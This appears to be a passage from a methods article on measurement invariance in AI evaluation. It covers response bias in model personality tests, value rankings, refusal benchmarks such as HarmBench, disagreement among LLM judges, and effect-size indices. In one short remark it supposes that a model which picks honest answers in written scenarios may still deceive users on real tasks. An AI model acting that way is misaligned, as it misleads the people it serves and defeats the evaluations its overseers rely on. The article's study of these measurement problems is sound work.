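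Raykov's claim that invariance is not sufficient for a comparison contradicts Leitgöb and colleagues, who write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". It is compatible with Robitzsch and Lüdtke's position that invariance is not necessary.

Bratt found a real case of survey data passing an invariance test despite a problem. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust in those countries was much lower in that round than in the rounds before and after, probably because people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer.

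Among the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, alignment flagged 18.3% of the parameters for political trust as non-invariant in round 10, compared with 27.1% in round 9 and 23.0% in round 11. By this measure, round 10 looked the most invariant, even though it was the round with the known fault. This is probably because the new format moved the answers to all the questions together, which a search for items that shifted differently from the others cannot detect.

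### Performance claims and trait claims

The standard argument doesn't apply to a comparison that makes no claim about a trait, such as "A solved more of these tasks than B under this protocol." That statement is true or false regardless of the loadings and intercepts. In variant 1, B has the higher average mark although A has more skill, and these two facts don't conflict.

A performance claim still requires both models to attempt the same tasks under the same protocol, and its wording must match how the answers were scored. If a language model marks the answers, the scores show only that this judge gave A higher marks. Saying that A solved more tasks assumes that the judge was right. Because a harness affects the result, the claim is about each model together with its harness.

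Random sampling can extend a performance claim beyond the tasks in the test. Suppose a company tests models A and B on 200 tasks drawn at random from a large backlog. A solves 20 tasks that B fails, and B solves 8 that A fails, so A leads by 6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval for A's lead across the backlog runs from about 1 to 11 points. The company can choose A to clear the backlog without asking what trait explains the difference. The result does not show which model would do better on next year's tasks if those are of a different kind.

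| Claim | What it needs besides the scores |
|---|---|
| A got more of these tasks right than B under this protocol | The same tasks and protocol for both models |
| A would do so again | Repeated runs of unchanged models |
| A would get more right across a wider pool of tasks | A random sample from that pool |
| A is more capable at mathematics | Evidence that the tasks measure mathematical skill in both models, and valid anchors or another reason to rule out DIF |
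| A is more honest | The same kind of evidence for honesty, and a link between test answers and conduct elsewhere |

Readers often move from a claim about performance to a claim about a trait without noticing, because the same words can express both. "A is better at mathematics" may mean only that A scored higher on a mathematics test. It becomes a trait claim when someone uses it to explain the score ("A won because it reasons better") or to predict results on problems unlike those in the test.

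If a model solves a task whose answer it has not seen, it can do that task under that protocol. Failure is weaker evidence, since another prompt might have worked. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and if two models score 70% and 65%, the lower-scoring one may still be able to do more. Scores for dispositions don't provide even a lower bound, because a model that picks the honest option in a written scenario may still deceive a user when it has a real task to complete.

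### GYROval: ranking models by their values

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) ranked twenty language models on two scales from research on human societies, one running from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to emancipation. Each of its 224 short scenarios offers two defensible courses of action. A model's score on a scale is the share of its answers on the secular or emancipative side.

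Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that the survey index of emancipative values lacks scalar invariance among humans, and they cite Welzel among those who think the requirement is too strict. But the human result is only weak evidence about their own instrument. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, three experts reviewed them, and no human sample has answered them. The study also did not test whether the scenarios work the same way in different language models.

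Didenko and colleagues claim that the order of the models is stable even though the scores are not. The average share was 0.573 when models acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged someone else's behaviour. They describe this difference as a failure of measurement invariance, but unequal averages alone don't show one, because each role had its own scenarios and models may really choose differently in different roles. The order was stable only at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, whereas T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative scale.

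"Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the emancipative option more often than GPT-5 in these scenarios" is sound as a performance claim. Didenko and colleagues keep to claims of this kind in their ethics statement, where they describe the scores as properties of a model's responses to these items in two languages. Elsewhere they use the language of traits, writing of a model's "expressed value disposition" and presenting the findings on the models' internal activations as strong support for construct validity.

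A stable ranking can't justify this step, because a stable bias also produces a stable ranking. Didenko and colleagues kept the two options in a fixed order, and the option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 items that they could classify automatically. If the remaining items follow the same pattern, a model with no preference between the options' content that picks the second option 70% of the time would score 0.67, well inside the twenty models' range of 0.55 to 0.84. This habit would raise its score in every role, theme and language, which would make the ranking look more reliable. A pilot found no substantial effect of option order, but the records don't include its sample size, models or effect sizes. The researchers plan to rerun some of the models with both orders.

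Balancing the order would remove this bias, but it would not connect the answers to how models behave. Didenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' stated values correlated below 0.3 with their choices in a donation task.

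## Differences between mean scores

Anyone who reads a gap between two average scores as a gap in a trait needs to know how much of it the trait accounts for. In the linear measurement model, an AI model's average score is its average intercept plus its average loading times its trait mean. Subtracting B's average from A's gives

score gap = λ̄_A(κ_A − κ_B) + [(τ̄_A − τ̄_B) + (λ̄_A − λ̄_B)κ_B],

where κ is the trait mean and a bar marks an average over the items. The first term is the *trait part*. The term in square brackets is the *measurement part*, the gap that would remain if A's trait mean fell to B's.

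In variant 1 of the running example, where item 4 favours B by 1.2, the two parts have opposite signs.

| | Items 1 to 3 (each) | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's expected score | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Model B's expected score | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Gap, A minus B | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Trait part | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Measurement part | 0 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

A is better by 0.2, but B appears ahead by 0.1 because the measurement part favours B by 0.3 (about 0.27 standard deviations of the average score). A longer test shrinks the measurement part only if the added items are fair. If only one of eight items favours B by 1.2, the measurement part is −0.15 and A is ahead again. If a quarter of the items favour B by 1.2, the measurement part is −0.3 however long the test is.

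When the loadings differ, the measurement part also depends on how good the models are. In variant 2, B's loading on item 4 is 0.5 instead of 1. A averages 5.2 and B averages 5.0, and this gap is correct only because B's trait mean is zero. If both models improve by two units on the trait, A averages 7.2 and B averages 6.75, so A's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.45 even though the trait difference between them hasn't changed.

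In variant 2, the split also depends on which model's average loading the analyst uses. Multiplying the trait gap by B's average loading instead of A's gives a trait part of 0.175 and a measurement part of 0.025. In either variant, the analyst can calculate the split only after placing both models on one scale, which requires valid anchors.

### When item biases cancel

Suppose item 3 disfavours B by 1.2 and item 4 favours B by the same amount. B's expected scores are then 5.0, 5.0, 3.8 and 6.2, which average 5.0. The measurement part is zero, so the averages differ by A's true lead of 0.2, even though half of the items are badly biased.

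This is a coincidence of these four items. Without item 3, B averages 5.4 and leads by 0.2. Without item 4, B averages 4.6 and trails by 0.6. Of the six possible two-item tests, two give the correct gap, two put A ahead by 0.8 and two put B ahead by 0.4. A shortened benchmark may therefore give an unfair average even when the full version gives a fair one.

Reweighting the items can also undo the cancellation. MMLU has almost six times as many law questions as chemistry questions. If a quirk of the answer format added 5 percentage points to B's law score and took 5 points off its chemistry score, the average of the two subject scores wouldn't change, but the average over all the questions in the two subjects would rise by 3.5 points. Didenko and colleagues found that value scores shifted with the framing of the scenarios, and they advise publishing scores together with the mix of items used.

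Biases cancel more dependably when the items are a random sample from a large pool in which the biases average out. If a quarter of the pool favours B by 1.2 and another quarter disfavours it by 1.2, the measurement part has a standard error of 0.42 for a random test of four items, which is twice A's true lead, and 0.08 for a random test of 100. The same reasoning applies to new tests drawn at random from that pool, but not to a test that someone else wrote.

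### Questionnaires and response bias

Psychologists design questionnaires so that a tendency to agree with every item cancels out. A neuroticism scale mixes forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", with reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". Before averaging, the analyst flips the answers to the reverse-keyed items, so that a 5 on a five-point scale becomes a 1. Agreeing with everything then raises a respondent's score on the forward-keyed items and lowers it on the reverse-keyed ones.

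Early chat models tended to agree with both an item and its reverse. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* measured this on a 50-item personality inventory by subtracting the average flipped score on reverse-keyed items from the average score on forward-keyed items. A program that always chose "strongly agree" would get 4. In a sample of about a million people, the average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. All three models date from 2023 or earlier.

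Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, most of them with openly available weights, on 29 instruments. Five of the instruments are scales for the "Big Five" personality traits, taken from a 300-item inventory, and the other 24 concern risk-taking. The researchers treat each model as one respondent and describe its answers by

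answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The response bias b is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item asks. After flipping, a forward-keyed item has an expected score of θ + b and a reverse-keyed item has θ − b. If a share r of the items is reverse-keyed, the composite score has an expected value of

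θ + (1 − 2r)b.

The gap between two models' mean scores is the difference in their trait levels, θ_A − θ_B, plus a measurement part, (1 − 2r)(b_A − b_B), where b is a model's bias and r is the share of reverse-keyed items. Suppose A has a trait level of 3.2 and no bias, while B has a trait level of 3.0 and a bias of 0.5. If every item is forward-keyed, A scores 3.2 and B scores 3.5. If every item is reverse-keyed, A scores 3.2 and B scores 2.5. An even mix gives the correct scores of 3.2 and 3.0. Invariance tests can't detect the bias in a questionnaire keyed in one direction, because it shifts every item equally.

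Meyer and colleagues tested whether respondents differ more in the trait or in bias by correlating their average raw answers to forward-keyed items with their average raw answers to reverse-keyed items. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Across nearly 21,000 people, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for the five personality traits. Across the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Under their equation, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

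Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Leaving them out lowers the models' figures only to about 78% to 87%. The bias also ran in both directions, with some models rejecting both an item and its reverse. "Agreement bias" is therefore too narrow a name, and a habit of pleasing the user doesn't obviously explain the bias.

These percentages describe the raw answers. How much of the bias reaches the published score depends on the keying. For neuroticism, bias makes up 84% of the combined variance of trait and bias, and the formula for the composite gives the following shares. (They assume that trait and bias are independent, and they leave out noise in single items.)

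| Share of reverse-keyed items | Weight of the bias in the score | Share of score variance due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 84% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 57% |
| 45%, as in the inventory's neuroticism scale | 0.1 | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

Balanced keying thus removes most of the part of a gap that comes from measurement, but it leaves little of a trait to compare. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how consistent answers are across items, was 0.85 to 0.96, which would count as excellent in human research. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero. A high alpha is therefore no evidence that a gap between two models' averages reflects a trait, because when all the items are keyed in the same direction, a precise and repeatable gap can consist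 almost entirely of bias.

Tasks that record choices instead of self-descriptions have the same problem. If the riskier gamble is always labeled B, a model biased toward the letter B will look risk-seeking.

Comparing a model's average with a human average is no safer. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every item scores near the midpoint once the analyst flips the reverse-keyed items, and that human averages lie there too. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. A model that answers 5 to all of them scores 3.2, and one that answers 1 to all of them scores 2.8. In a human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, averages on a different Big Five inventory ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. So a model whose answers don't depend on the questions can score like a fairly typical person, and two such models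 can differ by 0.4 even though neither has any trait for the scale to measure.

### Models that stand in for survey respondents

Response bias looks much less serious in an audit of models playing human respondents. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a 68-item Lithuanian survey about work and organisational change. Each model played 100 real employees, whose age, job and other details were in the prompt, and the researchers compared the answers with those of all 263 people in the human sample.

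Averaging the raw answers on the two questionnaires with items keyed in both directions largely cancels the trait and so measures the tendency to agree. By this measure, the models agreed more than people did by only 0.24 of the standard deviation between people. The difference was positive in 29 of the 37 models and ranged from −0.54 to +1.26.

In all 31 models that they tested for it, the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers was negative, as it is in people. This need not contradict Meyer and colleagues, because a model could add the same bias to every persona's answers without affecting a correlation calculated within that model. The agreement index is a better comparison, and it suggests a smaller problem. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the reason is the newer models, the personas or the presentation of all 68 items in one prompt. Showing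 earlier items did not remove the effect for Meyer and colleagues.

The larger fault in the audit was compression, meaning that the models avoided the ends of the scale. Within one respondent, answers had a standard deviation across items of 0.79 points for models and 1.19 for people. The models' average answer was also 0.49 points lower than people's. Balanced keying doesn't correct compression, because compression pulls forward-keyed and flipped reverse-keyed scores towards the same midpoint. Suppose a person and a model both have a trait level of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model's answers are a third closer to the midpoint of 3. The person averages 4.2 and the model 3.8. If both have a trait level of 1.8, the model averages 2.2, so its score is too high instead of too low.

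Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider such respondents good enough for a pilot study that needs only the direction of an effect, but they advise against replacing a human sample with them.

### From self-description to conduct

Questionnaires written for humans may cover the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this with items about what language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The final 100 items form five scales with alphas of at least 0.93. About half of the items originally written for the agree-or-disagree format were reverse-keyed. Human raters then judged how the same models behaved in open-ended conversations.

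The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with those ratings. Inconsistent ratings do not explain this. The ratings were most reliable for guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), yet their correlation with self-description on that scale was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but raters put it almost two standard deviations above the average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although with 25 models the confidence interval included zero.

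Two models with different averages on such a scale therefore do describe themselves differently, but this is weak evidence that they behave differently.

### Right-or-wrong items

Scalar invariance is enough for comparing averages of continuous scores, because the residuals average out to zero. They don't average out for right-or-wrong items. If an answer counts as right when a hidden continuous response behind it crosses a threshold, the scatter of the hidden responses affects the percentage of right answers.

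In this example, models A and B both have a trait mean of 0, a trait variance of 1 and a loading of 1 on every item. Their thresholds are also equal, so scalar invariance holds for the hidden responses. They differ only in their residuals, which have a standard deviation of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, perhaps because B's reasoning varies more from run to run. With normal distributions, the expected percentages of right answers are as follows.

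| Item | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 76% | 71% |
| Medium | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Hard | 1 | 24% | 29% |

On an easy item, most hidden responses lie above the threshold, so extra scatter moves more of them below it than above it. On a hard item, most lie below the threshold, so extra scatter moves more of them above it. If two models had the same average skill, the one with less scatter would score 5 points higher on a benchmark of easy questions and 5 points lower on a benchmark of hard ones. A balanced mix would hide the effect because these differences would cancel, and this cancellation also depends on the item set.

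The analyst needs strict invariance, which includes equal residual variances, to attribute a gap in average accuracy to the trait. Even then, the gap doesn't show which model has the higher trait mean, because a difference in the spread of the trait can also produce a gap. If B's residuals were like A's but its trait levels had a standard deviation of 1.5, the percentages would be the same as in the table.

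Estimating trait means instead of comparing percentages is of limited help. If every item is as easy as the one in the first row, B's results are exactly what we would expect from a model with A's residuals, a trait mean a third of a unit lower and a narrower spread of trait levels. A right-or-wrong mark shows only which side of one threshold a response fell on, so the answers don't determine the size of B's units. Marks with three or more levels have at least two thresholds, and if the distance between them is the same for both models, it can serve as a common unit.

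Right-or-wrong items of varied difficulty can also distinguish the two explanations. A weaker model should do worse on both easy and hard items, whereas a more erratic one should do worse on easy items but better on hard ones. This test requires equal thresholds and enough data at both ends of the difficulty range. Assuming equal residual variances makes the estimate much more stable, provided the assumption is true.

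### One average for several traits

So far we have assumed that each test measures one trait. If a test measures several, an item can look biased even if it works identically for every model.

HarmBench is a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. It is one of several datasets averaged in the HELM Safety leaderboard, four of which plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models passed 67% of HarmBench items on average, which leaves more room for differences between them than the other three datasets, where they passed 92% to 94%. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Two language models had judged the answers, and an item counted as passed only if both gave the answer full marks for safety.

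The researchers tested whether a single trait could explain which AI models passed which tests. They repeatedly hid a fifth of the results, fitted a statistical model to the rest and predicted the hidden part. Their main criterion was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability predicted for the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting a 67% chance of passing would score about 0.63. The standard one-trait model scored 0.470. A model with three traits, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, scored 0.258. These two scores correspond to typical predicted probabilities of about 63% and 77% for the actual outcome.

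This comparison overstates the three-trait model's advantage. A simpler one-trait model, in which all items have the same discrimination, scored 0.330. The standard model includes that simpler one as a special case and should not do so much worse, so part of its 0.470 probably comes from estimating 398 separate discriminations with only 81 respondents. The best one-trait model, which adds a minimum chance of passing, scored 0.322. The three-trait model still predicted better in all five rounds, and the result did not depend on the starting values.

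Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The traits behind direct requests and longer scenarios correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. When they removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293.

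A hypothetical benchmark illustrates how such a mixture produces apparent DIF. Three quarters of its items test refusal of dangerous requests, one quarter test copyright, and every item works the same way for every model.

| | Dangerous requests passed | Copyright items passed | Overall, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from developer A | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Model from developer B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

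A DIF test matches the two models because their overall scores are equal. It then finds that B's model passes copyright items 30 points more often and dangerous requests 10 points less often. These are real differences in two traits that the overall score averages, but they look like item bias. The difference is larger on the copyright items because they contribute less to the score used for matching. If we compare models that do equally well on copyright, the difference on those items disappears.

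Results on HarmBench were similar. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models within three bands of estimated refusal ability. Matching models on a single score produced 13 flags, and matching them separately for each type of request left 1. In a second test, the number fell from 17 to 2. Matching within seven subject areas, such as cybercrime and misinformation, left 2 flags in the first test and 5 in the second, nearly all of them in cybercrime.

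The drop doesn't prove that a mixture of traits caused it. If one developer's models had a filter that blocked long quotations, matching on the copyright score would remove the filter's effect too. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence from outside the scores, such as a test of the same models without the filter.

In either case, the overall average is a poor measure of which developer's models refuse more reliably. The two models in the invented example tie at 70% only because dangerous requests outnumber copyright items three to one. B's model would lead 70% to 60% if there were equal numbers of each, and A's would lead 80% to 70% if there were no copyright items.

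## Changes, effects and correlations when loadings differ

Developers often want to know which of two models a new prompt or a round of training helped more. This is easier to answer than which model is better, because each model serves as its own baseline. Subtracting a model's earlier average from its later one removes its intercepts, and in the linear model this leaves

change in score = average loading × change in trait.

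Suppose that the same change raises the trait by one unit in both models of the running example.

| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Model B, variant 1 (higher intercept on item 4) | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Model B, variant 2 (lower loading on item 4) | 5.0 | 5.875 | 0.875 |

In variant 1, the bonus on item 4 raises B's average by 0.3 both before and after, so it cancels out of the change. The averages rank the models wrongly both times, but the changes in them are correct. In variant 2, B's average rises an eighth less than A's, although both models improved equally. The order of the gains can also be wrong. If B's trait rose by 1.1 and A's by 1.0, B's average would rise by only 0.96, while A's would rise by 1.0. B's average rises more than A's only if B's trait rises more than 1/0.875, or about 1.14, times as much as A's.

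B's rise in score shows that its trait rose, because its average loading is positive. Ratios between B's gains are also valid. A second prompt that raises B's trait by half a unit raises its average by 0.4375, half of 0.875. An analyst can compare such ratios across models and report, for example, that the first prompt helped twice as much as the second in B but three times as much in A. This requires testing both prompts on the same items. If the analyst tested the first prompt on items 1 to 3 and the second on item 4, equal one-unit gains in B's trait would appear as 1.0 and 0.5.

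Sometimes a researcher needs only the direction of an effect. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, six language models simulated 2,058 American survey participants in experiments on biases in judgement. One experiment tested the sunk-cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because of the money or effort already put into it. In five of the six models, the effect ran in the opposite direction to the human one. Unequal loadings can't produce such a reversal as long as they are positive.

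Gains in the percentage of right answers are harder to compare, because the same trait gain adds fewer points near the top of the S-shaped curve. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a gain of one trait unit can add 23 percentage points for one model and 7 for a stronger one. An item that is simply easier for B has the same effect, so comparisons of percentage-point gains don't survive a scalar failure. Converting each percentage p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), solves the problem for a single item, because the log-odds rise by exactly 1 in both models. For an average over items of varied difficulty, the conversion solves it only approximately.

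### Changes that also alter the test

So far the change has affected only the trait. If it also affects how the items work, the formula becomes

change in score = old average loading × change in trait + change in average intercept + change in average loading × new trait level.

Suppose B's loading on item 4 in variant 2 is low because the length of its answers is limited. An upgrade removes the limit, and the loading rises from 0.5 to 1. If B's trait level stays at 2, its average rises from 6.75 to 7.0 with no gain in skill. A prompt that asks for a summary could instead raise the intercepts, if the judge gives higher scores to answers with summaries.

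An analyst can look for such effects by treating the answers before and after the change as two groups and testing invariance between them. The test would not detect a shift that is the same on every item, just as it does not when the two groups are different models.

The digital-twin study includes a test of this kind. Four models answered a 44-item Big Five inventory in the role of each survey participant. The researchers described the participants in seven ways, from demographics alone to a full profile with earlier questionnaire answers and results on judgement tasks. They compared *network loadings*, which measure how strongly an item is connected to the other items in its group when the remaining items are held constant. To test a difference, they repeatedly shuffled the group labels and checked whether the real difference was larger than the differences found after shuffling.

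The table gives the number of items whose network loadings differed. The comparisons with humans left out a few items that did not group stably or belonged to the wrong trait.

| Comparison | Gemma-4-31B-it | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics alone, against demographics plus task results | 12 | 21 | 0 | 9 |
| Demographics alone, against the full profile | 27 | 24 | 11 | 21 |
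| Full profile, against a profile keeping only the most relevant questionnaire answers | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Humans, against the full profile | 35 | 29 | 27 | 32 |

Adding the task results to the prompt changed almost half of the network loadings in gpt-oss-120b but none detectably in DeepSeek V4-Flash. A researcher comparing how much this addition changed each model's personality scores would therefore be comparing DeepSeek's change on a fairly stable scale with gpt-oss's change on a scale that had itself changed.

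Across the comparisons with humans on this inventory, 20 to 37 items had unequal network loadings, and most of these loadings were stronger in the models. Richer profiles made the models better at predicting people's answers but did not reduce the number of items with unequal loadings. In each comparison with humans on a second inventory, which had 60 items and 702 participants, fewer than half of the items differed.

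These counts are only a rough guide to the loadings in the linear model, because network loadings depend on correlations. In the running example, two items with loadings of 1 correlate at 0.5. If the trait variance falls from 1 to 0.25, they correlate at 0.2, although the loadings haven't changed. A prompt that makes the personas more alike could therefore look like a prompt that alters the items. Conversely, if a model pulls all its answers a third of the way towards the midpoint, every loading falls by a third but no correlation changes. The network test would not detect this, and every effect in that model would look a third too small.

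The study also raises a problem that equal loadings would not solve. Telling a model that a person is 65 may lead it to infer that the person is retired, in poorer health or on a different income. An apparent effect of age may then be the combined effect of all these inferences, and two models may make different ones.

### Slopes

Comparing regression slopes for a trait raises the same issue as comparing changes, but the direction of the error depends on whether the trait is the outcome or the predictor.

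Suppose the trait is the outcome and rises by 0.4 in both models each time their reasoning time doubles. In variant 2, A's average score rises by 0.4 and B's by 0.35, so the effect looks weaker in B. Now suppose the trait is the predictor and customer satisfaction rises by 0.5 per unit of the trait in both models. One point on B's score represents 1.14 units of the trait. Without noise, satisfaction would rise by 0.5 per point of A's score and 0.57 per point of B's, so the effect looks stronger in B. Noise in the four-item average shrinks these slopes to 0.40 and 0.43.

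Chen (2008), in *What Happens If We Compare Chopsticks With Forks?*, studied this problem for questionnaires developed in one country and used in another. For example, she asks whether self-esteem predicts life satisfaction equally well in the United States and China. Unequal loadings can create what she calls a "bogus interaction effect", in which a relationship seems to depend on culture when it doesn't.

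Guenole and Brown (2014), in *The consequences of ignoring measurement invariance for path coefficients*, measured the error in simulations with two groups of 1,000 respondents. Six items with three answer categories each measured the trait, and the true slope in the simplest case was 0.22 in both groups. The researchers halved the loadings of one, two or three items in the second group, then fitted a statistical model that wrongly assumed equal loadings.

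| Items with halved loadings | Trait as predictor: error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Trait as outcome: error in group 1 | Error in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | −5% | +6% | +6% | −6% |
| 2 of 6 | −9% | +16% | +13% | −13% |
| 3 of 6 | −11% | +23% | +14% | −18% |

When three items have loadings that differ between two groups and the trait is the predictor, equal slopes of 0.22 are estimated as about 0.20 and 0.27. Guenole and Brown treat errors below 10% as acceptable and conclude that researchers can ignore a single differing loading. That is too lenient for comparing groups, because the two slopes' errors have opposite signs. Errors of −5% and +6% make one of two equal slopes look 12% larger than the other.

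The two studies disagree about the direction of the error. Chen reports that when one group has lower loadings, the relationship looks weaker in that group if the loadings are on the predictor and stronger if they are on the outcome. Guenole and Brown describe her result and find the reverse, without explaining the discrepancy. The algebra supports Guenole and Brown. If the software uses loadings that are too high, it underestimates the trait's variance, so each unit of the estimated trait appears to have a larger effect on the outcome. When the score is a plain average, noise can reverse this for a predictor once it makes up roughly half of the score's variance, but it can't do so for an outcome. Noise therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

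Guenole and Brown also found errors of up to 11% when the loadings were equal and only the thresholds differed. This seems to contradict the rule that comparing slopes requires only metric invariance. The errors probably arose because they lowered only the bottom threshold of each uneven item, which widened the distance between its two thresholds and so affected the unit of the trait as well as the zero. When thresholds and loadings both differed on three items, the error in the second group reached 44% with the trait as predictor.

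Letting the uneven items differ between groups kept the errors within acceptable limits in every condition. But the analyst in the simulation knew in advance which items these were. The simulation also had enough respondents for the overall test of fit to reject every statistical model that ignored the problem. With only a few dozen AI models as respondents, the test could easily fail to do so.

### Correlations

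Unequal loadings leave latent correlations intact, but they do affect the correlation between two scores, because lower loadings make a score less reliable:

score correlation = latent correlation × √(reliability of score X × reliability of score Y).

In variant 2, the reliability of the four-item average is 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B. If the trait correlates at 0.5 with a perfectly measured second variable, the score correlations are 0.447 and 0.434. They differ much less than the models' changes, which differ by an eighth, and dividing each correlation by the square root of that model's reliability removes the difference.

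The digital-twin results fit this pattern. Correlations between the Big Five scores and other psychological scales came closest to the human ones when the models were given the full profile or its most relevant parts. Yet with those two prompts, Gemma-4-31B-it's network loadings differed from the human ones on 35 and 36 of the 44 items. Similar correlations are therefore poor evidence that a questionnaire works the same way for models and people.

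A difference in correlations also doesn't show that a trait has a stronger effect in one model. Suppose a second variable rises by 0.5 per unit of the trait in both models, and everything else that affects it has a variance of 0.75. The correlation is 0.5 in a model whose trait variance is 1, but only 0.28 in a model whose trait variance is 0.25, solely because the trait varies less.

### Language models as measuring instruments

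Loadings can also differ between the models that do the scoring. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different developers read managers' answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls. The models all used the same definitions, scales and instructions to score each call on thirteen measures, such as sentiment, uncertainty and integrity.

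The average rank correlation between two models' scores was only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. It was lowest, at 0.23, for a measure that explicitly told the models to count specific words and divide by the length of the text, so vague definitions can't fully explain the disagreement.

On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models' scores shared, and 33% came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others. The other 32% came from differences between models that varied from call to call. The consistent differences between models act like unequal intercepts and do not affect slopes or correlations. Without them, the shared differences between calls account for about 52% of the remaining variation (34.4 out of 66.6), which is close to the average rank correlation.

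Boustanifar and Mansouri then tested how each measure related to the company's stock return around the announcement. They kept the calls, control variables and regression the same and changed only the model that did the scoring. For sentiment and uncertainty, the sign and statistical significance of the coefficient were stable, but its size varied by up to 60%. For other measures, the sign and significance could change too.

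Unequal loadings would change the size of a coefficient but not its sign, because multiplying a score by a positive number can't turn a positive slope into a negative one. Where the sign changed, the scoring models must have responded to partly different features of the text, although the change matters less when both coefficients are close to zero. The sign can change even when the models' scores agree moderately. If one model's scores correlate at 0.2 with returns and at 0.52 with another model's scores, the second model's scores could correlate with returns at anything from −0.73 to 0.94. Even if the two models' scores correlate at 0.85, the range is −0.35 to 0.69.

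Averaging the seven models' scores helped more with ranking the calls than with estimating score levels. The averaged rankings had a reliability of at least 0.80 on ten of the thirteen measures, but the averaged levels were that reliable on only five. Newer frontier models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained. An AI evaluation that uses one judge to show, for instance, that honesty falls as tasks get longer has the same weakness. Repeating the analysis with a judge from another developer would show whether the sign of the effect depends on the judge, but it would not detect a bias that both judges share.

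## Measuring the size of the failure: dMACS and related indices

Differences in loadings and intercepts between models matter only if they are large enough to change a conclusion. A significance test measures how strong the evidence is that the loadings or intercepts differ at all. Because that evidence depends on the number of respondents as well as the size of the difference, the test doesn't measure the size itself.

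Suppose a judge adds 0.05 points to B's marks on one item of the running example, and the analyst has 10,000 runs of each model. If the trait levels are known, the standard error is 0.014, so the difference is highly significant, yet it moves the four-item average by only about 0.01. If the bonus were instead 0.5 but the groups contained 21 and 11 respondents, a test would miss the difference about three times in four. *A Taxonomy of Effect Size Measures* (Meade, 2010) notes that sample size affects the power of these tests.

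Sühr and colleagues would reject strong invariance between humans and language models if the item parameters differ significantly. This is a sound test of exact equality, but a language model is easy to run many times, and with enough runs almost any real difference becomes significant.

A change in model fit, however large, doesn't measure how many points the failure adds to anyone's score. *Evaluation of Five Effect Size Measures of Measurement Non-Invariance for Continuous Outcomes* (Gunn, 2019) reviews the usual rules and shows that some methodologists replace the common limit of 0.010 on drops in the comparative fit index with 0.002. The drop also depends on how strongly the items load on the trait and on whether the groups are the same size, and studies disagree about whether it depends on the total sample size. The index is also not very sensitive to differences in means, which unequal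 intercepts distort.

### The dMACS formula

In *Effect Size Indices for Analyses of Measurement Equivalence* (2011), Nye and Drasgow proposed dMACS, an index that measures the size of an invariance failure. It is named after the analysis of mean and covariance structures on which it is based. They tried it on personality data from American, Greek and Chinese samples and found failures of varying size, which they linked to differences in group averages and in who would pass a selection test.

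The index compares a reference group with a *focal group*, usually the group that the analyst suspects the test of treating unfairly. With A as the reference group and B as the focal group, the formula for one item is

dMACS = √( ∫ (Ŷ_A(θ) − Ŷ_B(θ))² f_B(θ) dθ ) / SD.

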